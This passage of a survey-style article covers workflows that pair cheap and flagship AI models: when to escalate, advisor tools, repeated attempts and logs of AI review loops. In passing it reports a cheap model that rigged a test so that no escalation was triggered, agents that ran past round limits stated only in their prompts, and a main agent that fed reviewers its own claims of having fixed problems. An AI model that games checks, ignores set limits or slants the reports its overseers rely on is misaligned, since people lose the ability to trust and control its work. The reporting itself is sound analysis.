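Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, and κ is a fixed penalty for each one. These are the success rates for some of the arrangements, with the cost of each evaluation in parentheses:

| Who or what decides | Software bugs | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash works alone | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
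| Pro works alone | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |
| Coordinating model | 29.3% ($15.77) | 30.0% ($18.47) | 87.5% ($6.16) |
| Random timing | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| Every opportunity, up to four | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
| Fixed rule (start, end and when stuck) | 41.3% ($21.50) | 34.7% ($27.47) | 83.3% ($7.13) |
| Learned controller | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |

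The timing of consultations mattered a great deal on the software bugs. The controller and the random arrangement both consulted Pro between two and three times per task, but the controller's fix rate was 20 percentage points higher. The arrangement that consulted at every opportunity also did worse than the controller, probably because it used up its four consultations early. The controller made more than half of its requests on this benchmark just before delivering the work.

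A simple fixed rule provided much of the benefit. The controller fixed software bugs in about 10 more runs out of 150 than the rule did, which could be chance, and the two tied on command-line tasks. Asking more often also helped with the bugs. With up to ten consultations per task instead of four, asking at every opportunity fixed 54.7% of them, more than the controller did, for about $28. On customer-service tasks, the extra consultations lowered the success rate.

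The trial covers only one pair of models, and some of the gap between Flash and Pro comes from their different effort settings. Running Flash alone at higher effort might have been a cheaper way to improve it, but the trial did not include that setup.

Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets one Claude model consult another, also reports that the cheaper model tends to consult the other too seldom on coding tasks. Anthropic sells both models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 hadn't consulted the other model by its second turn, a short reminder raised its success rate by about seven points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet models and slightly hurt the performance of Opus models, which usually consult at an appropriate rate without one.

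Prompting a cheap model to consult the expensive one can also hurt performance. On tasks where the cheap model normally waited until at least its seventh turn to ask, the early reminder was associated with a drop of three to four points, perhaps because the model asked before it had learned enough about the problem. A stricter instruction, to consult before making any change, raised Haiku's success on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about four.

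The software company Cognition had more trouble with its own cheap model, SWE-1.5. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which this small, fast coding model could consult Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "smart friend". The pair was fast and cheap, but SWE-1.5 was poor at choosing when to consult Sonnet and what questions to send. Results were better when Sonnet received the whole history with a broad question, such as what to do next, than when SWE-1.5 chose which details to send.

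SWE-1.6, its successor, matches Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench, but Yan writes that it still isn't good enough in this role. Apparently a cheap model can catch up on a benchmark before it learns when to consult a stronger one. The arrangement did work well between Claude and GPT flagships, where each model handed over the kinds of work the other did better. Yan gives no scores for any of these pairs.

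An agent can also give up too easily. *Knowing When to Stop (2026)* studies coding agents that run into a fault in their environment. It distinguishes over-persistence, where the agent keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it can't succeed, from premature handoff, where the agent abandons a problem it could still have solved. A reminder to ask for help addresses over-persistence but may make premature handoff worse.

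### Signals for escalation

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, since the model only has to write a number, but in the tests of single models it did not reliably show which answers were wrong.

A workflow can also escalate to the expensive model when several answers from the cheap one disagree. *Inference-Time Distillation* combines this method with examples of an expensive model's work, which the cheap model reads before each step. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and makes a different mistake each time it is wrong. Three answers will all agree only about 22% of the time, so the workflow will escalate often. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the workflow never escalates. The method also multiplies the cheap model's cost, and it is harder to apply to code because two correct programs can look different.

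A failed test is better evidence, but only of faults the test covers. If the cheap model has rigged the test, as in Mane's trial, the test won't trigger escalation. Some work also produces hardly any visible errors. On the customer service tasks, Sowietzki and colleagues' controller often consulted Pro midway through a conversation even though nothing had visibly failed.

A router chooses a model before the work starts, so it doesn't rely on the cheap model's self-assessment, but its choice also can't take into account how the attempt goes. Sowietzki and colleagues tested the router RouteLLM, which fixed 30.0% of the software bugs for $25.03, while their controller fixed 48.0% for $22.09.

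Another method tested, AutoMix, has the cheap model check its finished answer and pass the task to the expensive one if the check fails. It fixed 52.0% of the bugs but cost $59.68, more than having Pro do everything. On command-line tasks it scored 22.0%, barely above Flash alone, so most of the failures there presumably passed the self-check. None of these trials compared all four signals on the same tasks.

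Kilo sells a coding agent with a setting that chooses models automatically. In Kilo's published results, this setting solved 46.7% of tasks at $0.22 per task attempted, while GPT-5.5 solved 74.2% at $0.82. That is about $0.47 per solved task with the automatic setting and $1.10 with GPT-5.5. The saving is only useful to customers who can tell which tasks failed.

### Advice that the cheap model ignores

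Asking at the right time doesn't help if the cheap model ignores the answer. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the controller's remaining failures on software bugs, and of 71% when the workflow asked up to ten times. An AI judge sorted the failures, and human checkers confirmed that relevant advice had reached the cheap model in these cases. On customer service tasks, the model ignored less than 7% of the advice.

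By contrast, small models in the debate experiments readily dropped right answers to conform. Sowietzki and colleagues don't establish the cause. One possibility is that changing an exam answer takes a few words, while following late advice about a program can mean redoing much of the work.

To prevent this, Anthropic suggests instructing the cheap model to give the advice serious weight and warning it that passing its own test doesn't prove the advice wrong. If the evidence conflicts with the advice, the model should ask again instead of silently choosing a side. Customers can't easily check whether it does, because they receive the newest Opus model's advice in encrypted form.

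### Vendors' results

Anthropic has published success figures for several pairs. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) and the last two from The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. BrowseComp tests web research, and the other two benchmarks test coding.

| Pair | Benchmark | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 advises | SWE-bench Multilingual | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
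| Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 advises | BrowseComp | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | 85% below Sonnet alone |
| Sonnet 5, Fable 5 advises | SWE-bench Pro | About 92% of Fable's score | 63% of Fable's cost |
| Fable 5 plans, Sonnet 5 executes | BrowseComp | 96% of Fable's score | 46% of Fable's cost |

The saving in the first row may not come from the advice, because Sonnet had reasoning on when it worked alone and off when it had an adviser, and the pair also used a special prompt. Haiku's result is a fairer comparison, since all the BrowseComp runs had reasoning off. Its gain is too large to be chance, but Haiku with an adviser still did much worse than Sonnet alone.

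In the third row, Sonnet 5 consulted Fable about once per task. Without Sonnet 5's score when working alone, we can't tell how much the advice contributed. Anthropic notes that the benefit shrinks as the cheap model's ability approaches the adviser's, so a near-frontier model may gain less from advice than the cheap models in these older pairs did.

### When the flagship plans

In *LLM Benchmarks*, the developer Akita (2026) tested planner-executor workflows by having pairs of models build a small chat application, which was graded out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 working alone scored 97, took 18 minutes and cost about $4.

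In the first of three rounds, Opus or GPT-5.4 could hand work to a cheaper model, and the prompt strongly encouraged it. Neither did in any of seven setups. Akita says this was because the parts of the application depended too heavily on one another to divide.

In the second round, the planner was not allowed to write code, and the pairs scored between 90 and 95. In the third round, Opus directed each executor from outside its program, and a pair with Kimi K2.6 tied with Opus working alone at 97. That pair cost roughly $5 to $7 in total, nearly all of it for the planning. No pair beat Opus alone on quality.

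The plans still helped the weaker models a great deal. With Opus planning, GLM 5.1's score rose from 46 to 93, Qwen 3.6 Plus's from 71 to 94, and Kimi's from 87 to 97. GLM's main fault was inventing functions that didn't exist, and plans that named the real ones prevented this.

A few pairs were also cheaper than the flagship alone. A pair of GPT-5.4 models at different effort settings scored 94 for about $1 to $3, while Akita puts GPT-5.4 alone at about $16. But the costs are rough, and Akita's post lists both $1.10 and $4 for Opus alone. The test covered one simple application, built from scratch. Akita expects planning to help more on many similar, independent tasks, such as making the same change to 50 files.

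Akita also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as an executor, hadn't written any of the application it seemed to have completed. A technical fault had stopped it, and Opus had done the work through a fallback. Testers who don't check the logs can therefore credit the cheap model with the flagship's work.

### Letting the cheap model try several times

A developer can also skip the expensive model and spend the money on more attempts by the cheap one. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano attempt each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified eight times (*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, 2026). A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79.0%, and the one the system chose was correct for 76.4%.

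The same cheap model chose among the proposed changes by reading them and the bug report, without running the changes. Some copies judged each change separately, and others compared two changes at a time. The change that won the most comparisons became the answer. A cheap model's own ranking can therefore recover most of the benefit of extra attempts, at least on these bugs.

This approach saved little money. The eight attempts cost about $0.90 per bug, and comparing every pair three times raised the total to $1.10. The success rate was 76.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning has a published score of 76.4% at $1.05, although the two costs come from different setups.

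Comparing two changes tends to work better than judging one at a time. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B approved 94% of correct changes but rejected only 4% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless. Its comparisons of two changes were only slightly better than chance, but access to the rest of the code improved them and raised the share of bugs fixed from 67.0% to 69.6%.

In theory, repetition can make up for weak comparisons. If a model prefers the correct change with probability ½ + σ, and r comparisons are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most:

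```
e^(−2rσ²)
```

A model that is right 60% of the time (σ = 0.1) would need about 100 comparisons to lower this limit to 13%. In practice, going from 3 comparisons per pair to 15 raised the cost from $1.10 to $1.85, and success fell slightly to 75.9%. Repeated judgments by one model are probably far from independent.

When a reliable check exists, running the candidates is better than having models judge them. On a puzzle about stacking blocks, the first attempt by another Qwen model was right 59.5% of the time. A program that checked the plans raised this to 99.0%. Model judges did equally well but increased total token use sixfold. On competitive programming, choosing by the public tests and choosing by model judgment each raised the score from 70.2% to 75.2%. On a task that required writing sentences with certain concepts, model judgment lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%.

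More attempts can't replace a flagship on problems the cheap model never solves. Of the bugs the GPT-5.4 nano system missed, 89% had no correct solution among its eight attempts, and doubling the number of attempts raised the share of bugs with at least one correct solution only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Those missed bugs with no correct solution are the ones worth escalating, but the system has no direct way to identify them.

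### Lower effort and better instructions

Some developers may not need a second model. In the Anthropic article *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) recommends testing a stronger model at low effort, because it can cost less than a weaker model at high effort. Staying with one model also makes better use of caching, because a cached prompt works only for the model that processed it. A stronger model brought in partway through has to process the earlier text again.

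Instructions can close part of the gap too. On a customer support test, Sonnet 5 at low effort cost 1 cent per ticket and got 88.9% right, while Opus 5 at low effort cost 2.6 cents and got 98.9%. After Claude read Sonnet's failures and added rules to Sonnet's prompt, Sonnet matched Opus at no extra cost on the tickets used to write the rules. On 14 new tickets, Sonnet scored 90.5% at about a fifth of the cost of the original setup with Opus 4.8, which scored 78.6%.

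*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) adapts the instructions to each model's typical failures on a banking benchmark. One configuration also sends difficult situations to a larger model, so the saving in the title does not measure the effect of escalation alone. The saving also leaves out the developer's time, and the method requires a way to tell which runs succeeded.

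## Logs and reports from working systems

Most of the experiments and trials so far used tasks with known answers. Logs from working systems show how many rounds a loop ran and what the reviewer reported, but seldom whether the reviewer was right, because people at work rarely have an answer key. They do cover real jobs, though, some of which lasted weeks.

### 111 reviews of 20 documents

Abdo and Brom (2026) give the fullest count in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. They logged nine of their own jobs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including a numerical solver, video-analysis software, two technical books and the paper itself. In their workflow, the main agent writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list before the work starts. A separate session checks each document against a fixed list of defects and rates each finding as blocking, serious or an observation.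 The main agent fixes the blocking findings, passes the rest to the user, and isn't supposed to ask for a second review.

The reviewer's instructions describe "no defect found" as the answer to expect most of the time. It gave that answer in 5 of the 111 reports that survive:

| Document | Number | Reviews | Reviews with no findings | Blocking findings | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
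| Specification | 4 | 37 | 0 | 35 | 185 |
| Plan | 4 | 32 | 1 | 11 | 158 |
| Task list | 4 | 27 | 3 | 18 | 112 |
| Execution log | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| Archive record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 111 | 5 | 75 | 508 |

For 15 of the 20 documents, the first review included at least one blocking finding. The most common were technical claims without proof, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and checks that nobody could run as written. These may be worth fixing, but they wouldn't necessarily make the finished work wrong, as a double charge would. Abdo and Brom didn't check how many of the 508 findings were real.

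In the three projects whose transcripts show the order of the reviews, 51 of 82 reviews were repeats that the workflow didn't call for, and they used about three-quarters of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of the repeats came after a report with no blocking findings, though such a report could still list lesser faults. In six of those 30, the reviewer found a blocking problem in the revised document.

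These projects provide some evidence about a stopping rule that the experiments on repeated review did not test, which is to end the loop after a round with no blocking findings. The rule would have saved about half of the reviewer's tokens. It would also have skipped six reviews that reported blocking faults, though some of those faults may have come from edits made after the rule would have ended the loop.

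The main agent kept this loop going by asking for more reviews. After Abdo and Brom told it to "carry on with the adjustments and checks", it had three documents reviewed six or seven times each within one two-hour period. In the project with the most reviews, it started 47 of the 63 without any new message from them.

An agent may not stop at a limit that appears only in its instructions. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues of writer and reviewer loops for scientific software. Loops ran past their limits when those limits appeared only in the prompt, and one with a limit of 30 rounds reached 67. Abdo and Brom also cite an experiment in which models were repeatedly asked to tidy code that was already clean, and every model kept editing for several turns.

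Some long loops do find many defects to fix. In another case that Abdo and Brom cite, Joel Abenhaim had an agent remove a central design assumption from a program of more than 700,000 lines. The agent made 31 audit passes and fixed 201 defects before anyone ran the result.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and are its only users. Claude analysed logs that it had written. Nearly all the recorded responses came from one model, Claude Opus 5, so the many repeats were not caused by differences in strength or price between models.

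### An audit that settled unevenly

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a loop that did reach a clean report. Claude sessions checked 7,152 lines of instructions, in eight files, for seven other Claude agents that process software tickets. The sessions looked for inconsistencies, and Calboreanu's team corrected them between rounds. The audit took nine rounds over about five weeks.

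| Round | Files read together | Defects found | High-severity defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The count fell overall but rose three times, partly because the auditors read more files together as the audit went on and could find faults they couldn't have seen before. Corrections may also have introduced new inconsistencies or exposed old ones, and the record doesn't show how much each cause contributed. From round six onward, every audit covered all eight files, but the counts were still uneven, at 1, 4, 1 and 0.

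A round that found few defects was a poor sign that the work was finished. Stopping the audit after round six, which found one minor defect, would have left five defects in place, including three of the five that Calboreanu rated as high severity. In one of them, found in round eight, one agent wrote a field called priority_score but a second agent looked for fix_priority. The second agent might have produced an empty list without any error message.

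Calboreanu stopped after one clean round because another full audit would have been expensive, but recommends that anyone repeating the study wait for two consecutive clean rounds. Model output varies from run to run, so a single clean report may be due to chance.

A side test compared reviewers on a small set of instructions with five planted defects. Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five in each of three runs. In a pilot, the cheaper and older Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same defect every time, a mismatch between two files much like the one in round eight. This is only one defect, but it suggests that a loop with a cheap reviewer might reach a clean report sooner because the reviewer misses the remaining defects.

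### "Reject", "strip" or "ignore"

In Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, the engineer Shane Schisler describes a review loop that failed to settle even though all of its reviewers were right about the main fault. Schisler had asked an agent to add a safer way for users to change their email address. The application had to check the user's password and send a confirmation to the old address before it changed anything.

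The writer built this correctly, but it left an older route in place. Any program could still send an updated user record to the application, which would save the new email address without confirmation. The run then went as follows:

1. In the first review, the security reviewer reported the bypass as the only blocking finding. The writer changed the old route to return an error whenever a request contained an email field. This broke other parts of the application, which normally sent back the whole user record, email included, to change something else.
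2. The writer repaired that damage. In the second review, the reviewers for security, access control, architecture and code quality all reported the bypass again, with seven blocking findings among them.
3. The third round didn't resolve it. The loop reached its limit after about half an hour, with 37 findings still open, seven of them blocking, and the bypass still there.

The reviewers agreed that the bypass was real but worded the remedy differently. One wanted the application to "reject" an email change sent by the old route, another to "strip" the email from the request, and a third to "ignore" it. The writer received these as separate items in one list. Schisler blames the differences in wording, because no single revision could satisfy all three.

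That explanation is only partly convincing. The sender's request succeeds and the email stays the same whether the field is stripped or ignored, so either remedy would have closed the bypass without breaking anything. Only "reject" conflicted with the others, and the writer had already tried it and seen it fail. Schisler also suggests that the writer revised one file at a time and lost track of how the old route and the new confirmation had to work together. That fits the sequence at least as well, because the second-round repair seems to have reopened the hole that the error message had closed. Schisler didn't repeat the run with one agreed remedy, which would have helped separate the two explanations, and he doesn't name the models.

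Schisler recommends handing a run to a person if the number of blocking findings hasn't fallen between the last two rounds. Here, that rule would have stopped the loop after the second review, when the number rose from one to seven. He also treats a flat or rising total of findings as a warning. In Calboreanu's audit, that warning would have come in round three, and the audit reached a clean report six rounds later, but asking a person a needless question usually does less harm than leaving a security hole open.

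Schisler writes that most runs in the same set of tests converged cleanly, but gives no figures. He worries mainly that a pipeline that stops at its limit looks the same from outside as one that has finished.

### More than fifty rounds overnight

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a long review loop at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. A second session reviews each change before the author submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Several agents then search the pull request for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. Unresolved findings block the change. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must also approve it.

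One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review in a single night, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The developer and blogger paddo reports in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds, with a request that the author rethink the change. All the reviewers in Anthropic's process are Claude, so very long review loops can occur without models from rival developers.

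InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. A reviewer like that would rarely run out of things to report, because a large program contains far more old code than new. But InfoQ lists this as a separate problem, so it may not explain the overnight loop.

The process as a whole seems to work well. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. The number undone may not have fallen, since undoing a 40% smaller share of twice as many changes means undoing 20% more of them. The team also relies on tests, gradual releases and quick reversals, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reviewers.

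Cognition runs a similar loop between its coding agent, Devin, and a reviewer called Devin Review. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. The loop often runs for several rounds and finds new bugs each time, which Yan says isn't always welcome because it can take a while.

Cognition got its best results when the reviewer started without any of the writer's context. The writer then uses its context on the user's request to choose which findings to act on, which Yan considers key to preventing endless loops. Yan doesn't report how many findings were false or how often the loop failed to end. Cognition sells both products.

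In practice, a reviewer can easily lose its independence. In 39 of the 81 review requests that Abdo and Brom could read, the main agent had added its own comments, such as a claim that it had fixed the problems found earlier.

*What if loops are the problem?*, an AI Tinkerers notice for a talk, describes another developer, who built a tool called Loopbreaker after an AI reviewer reached 13 passes and kept finding new reasons not to release the code. Before a review begins, Loopbreaker freezes the list of behaviors the code must show, and evidence has to relate to something on that list. In the payment example, the list might have included "never charge a customer twice" but not every safeguard the reviewer thought of later. Freezing the list limits the search, but the review can then miss a requirement that nobody thought to include.

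### Adding a second developer's model

paddo thinks Anthropic's process is good but lacks a reviewer from another developer. In paddo's own setup, Claude reviews a change first, then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews it too. Claude checks the second model's findings against the code and discards the false ones.

Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, the second model reviewed a change after Claude 51 times. These are the results:

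- In 45 of the 51 reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real.
- In 29, it found a serious one.
- About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

Codex and Grok separately found one of the serious bugs, which made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let one user read a different user's files.

The 29 reviews covered only about ten different changes, and 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request, so the figures are weak evidence that Claude lets serious bugs through more than half the time. The developer ran Claude's reviews at medium effort, and a few of the bugs were in code added after Claude's review. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo spot-checked them. Claude also judged which findings were real.

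The log has no comparison with a second review by Claude, which would have found some of the same bugs. In Song's experiment with planted errors, two reviews by Claude found considerably more errors than one review did. A set of coding tests on changes from a real project supports paddo's view better. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at four effort settings, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. Repeating a review with the same model is unlikely to fix errors this consistent. But on one change, no model from any developer passed.

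A second model can also keep a review loop going. The pull request with 12 of the serious finds went through repeated rounds, and each turned up more bugs in the handling of refunds. Many were real, although some may have come from the previous round's fixes. That loop had no limit on rounds, and paddo now recommends a limit of three. Paddo has not measured whether each reviewer is worth having, and wrote of Grok, "I just like that it disagrees."

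### Cheap reviewers under an expensive coordinator

Few first-hand reports describe a cheap model and a flagship in the same workflow. In Cognition's experiment with SWE-1.5 and in Mane's setup, the cheap model did the writing. The internet company Cloudflare instead gives cheaper models part of the reviewing. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that has run on tens of thousands of code changes by Cloudflare engineers.

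Cloudflare's first attempt gave a model the change and a rough prompt to find bugs. The model produced vague suggestions, invented syntax errors, and advised engineers to add error handling to functions that already had it. The current system divides the work by difficulty:

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 |
| Code quality, security and performance reviewers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex |
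| Documentation and release reviewers | Kimi K2.5 |

Up to seven reviewers read a change at once. The coordinator merges duplicate findings, drops speculative or trivial ones, and reads the code itself to check uncertain ones. It then posts a single comment. For very small changes, Sonnet replaces Opus as the coordinator.

Cloudflare writes that the most valuable part of a prompt is telling a model what not to report. It tells its security reviewer not to report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, suggest extra protection where the main defense is adequate, or report faults in code that the change doesn't affect. These exclusions would have removed some of the later findings in the payment example, and probably most findings from a reviewer that concentrates on old code.

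The coordinator also favors approval. One warning doesn't block an otherwise sound change, and an engineer can override the system by writing "break glass" in a comment. This makes an endless dispute less likely, but a real fault that the coordinator rates too low will get through.

The expensive model's main job here is to judge findings, and models have a mixed record at this task. In Qiu and Gill's experiments, a critic that checked a reviewer's findings made the reviews worse until it had to cite code as evidence. Cloudflare's coordinator can check findings in a similar way because it can open the source files. But the Cloudflare engineers who call the system's accuracy "impressive" also built it.

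Anthropic, Cognition, Cloudflare and paddo all filter out doubtful findings before anyone acts on them. Contrast Security's writer apparently received every finding in a flat list. A coordinator that merged "reject", "strip" and "ignore" into one instruction might have saved that run. But paddo's pull request still went through round after round despite its filter, because many of the findings were real.

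None of these reports includes a count of the rounds in a loop between a cheap writer and a flagship reviewer. In the long loops where the models are known, they were mostly copies of Claude, so a loop can run long without a gap in price. We can't tell from the logs whether a gap makes it longer.

### Models that yield and models that argue

Users often describe some models as giving in at once and others as defending their work. In one of the more detailed accounts, *Agree to Disagree in Agent Land*, the developer Slavozard had Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.2, both at high effort settings, write the same program, then questioned each about its choices. The program had to combine several AI components and run slow tasks in the background while it did other work.

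The two models made much the same mistakes. Both handled the background tasks inefficiently, and neither used a feature of the software library that would have handled them better. If one had reviewed the other's code, it might well have approved both choices.

When criticized, Opus immediately agreed with every objection, and the conversation ended after five turns. Its explanations of what it should have done were mostly correct, though it still confused the two methods in a couple of places. Codex defended its design and denied that the library had the feature until Slavozard pasted in the documentation. It also pointed out that two tasks running at once might interfere with each other through shared settings. Slavozard, who had missed this, changed some of the original code in response.

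Slavozard's main objections were right, so Opus was right to accept them, but the conversation doesn't show what it would have done with a bad objection. Codex was more stubborn, which didn't necessarily make it the better partner. Its resistance produced one useful point and one false claim, which a person corrected using the documentation. In an automatic loop, the reviewer would have had to find that documentation itself, or the argument could have continued.

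The questions may have affected the answers too. Slavozard asked why the models had used one method and not another, which implies that the other was better. In the debate experiments, changes in wording clearly affected how often a model gave up its answer.

These reputations also don't seem to last. Slavozard found a Claude model compliant and an OpenAI model stubborn, but Mowshowitz's impression of later models from the same two developers was closer to the reverse. The two writers had different tasks and ways of arguing. Both were describing flagships or models close to them, so neither account is much of a guide to how a cheap model responds to criticism.

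### The runs that nobody writes up

Reports can give a badly distorted impression because people have little reason to publish an ordinary review that found two bugs and ended. They write about a loop that lasted all night or a bug that only a second model caught, and companies write about systems they sell or are proud of.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 review loops, of which 970 settle and 30 don't. If its engineers write up one in ten of the failures and one in 500 of the successes, readers will see three failures and about two successes. They may conclude that most loops fail, although only 3% of these did.

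Abdo and Brom avoided part of this problem by including every job they ran with the final version of their workflow over about seven weeks. Even so, one project produced 29 of the 30 repeat reviews that followed a report without blocking findings. Similarly, 12 of paddo's serious finds came from a single pull request. Together, these results suggest that long loops are concentrated in a few jobs, which fits Schisler's remark that most runs converge. But the number of projects is small, and one group's habits could account for much of the pattern.

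Public repositories hold a much larger record of ordinary work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, study pull requests in which AI agents contributed code and AI agents reviewed it. Their data leave out human reviewers, so a person may have settled some of the disputes between agents. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) covers 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 projects, and sorts the reasons some went unresolved into ten categories. An unresolved comment may be a false alarm, or it may identify a real fault that the developer chose not to fix.

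Such records also omit any review done before a pull request exists. According to Osmani, Lunt and Wang, most reviewing on the Claude Code team now happens at that stage.
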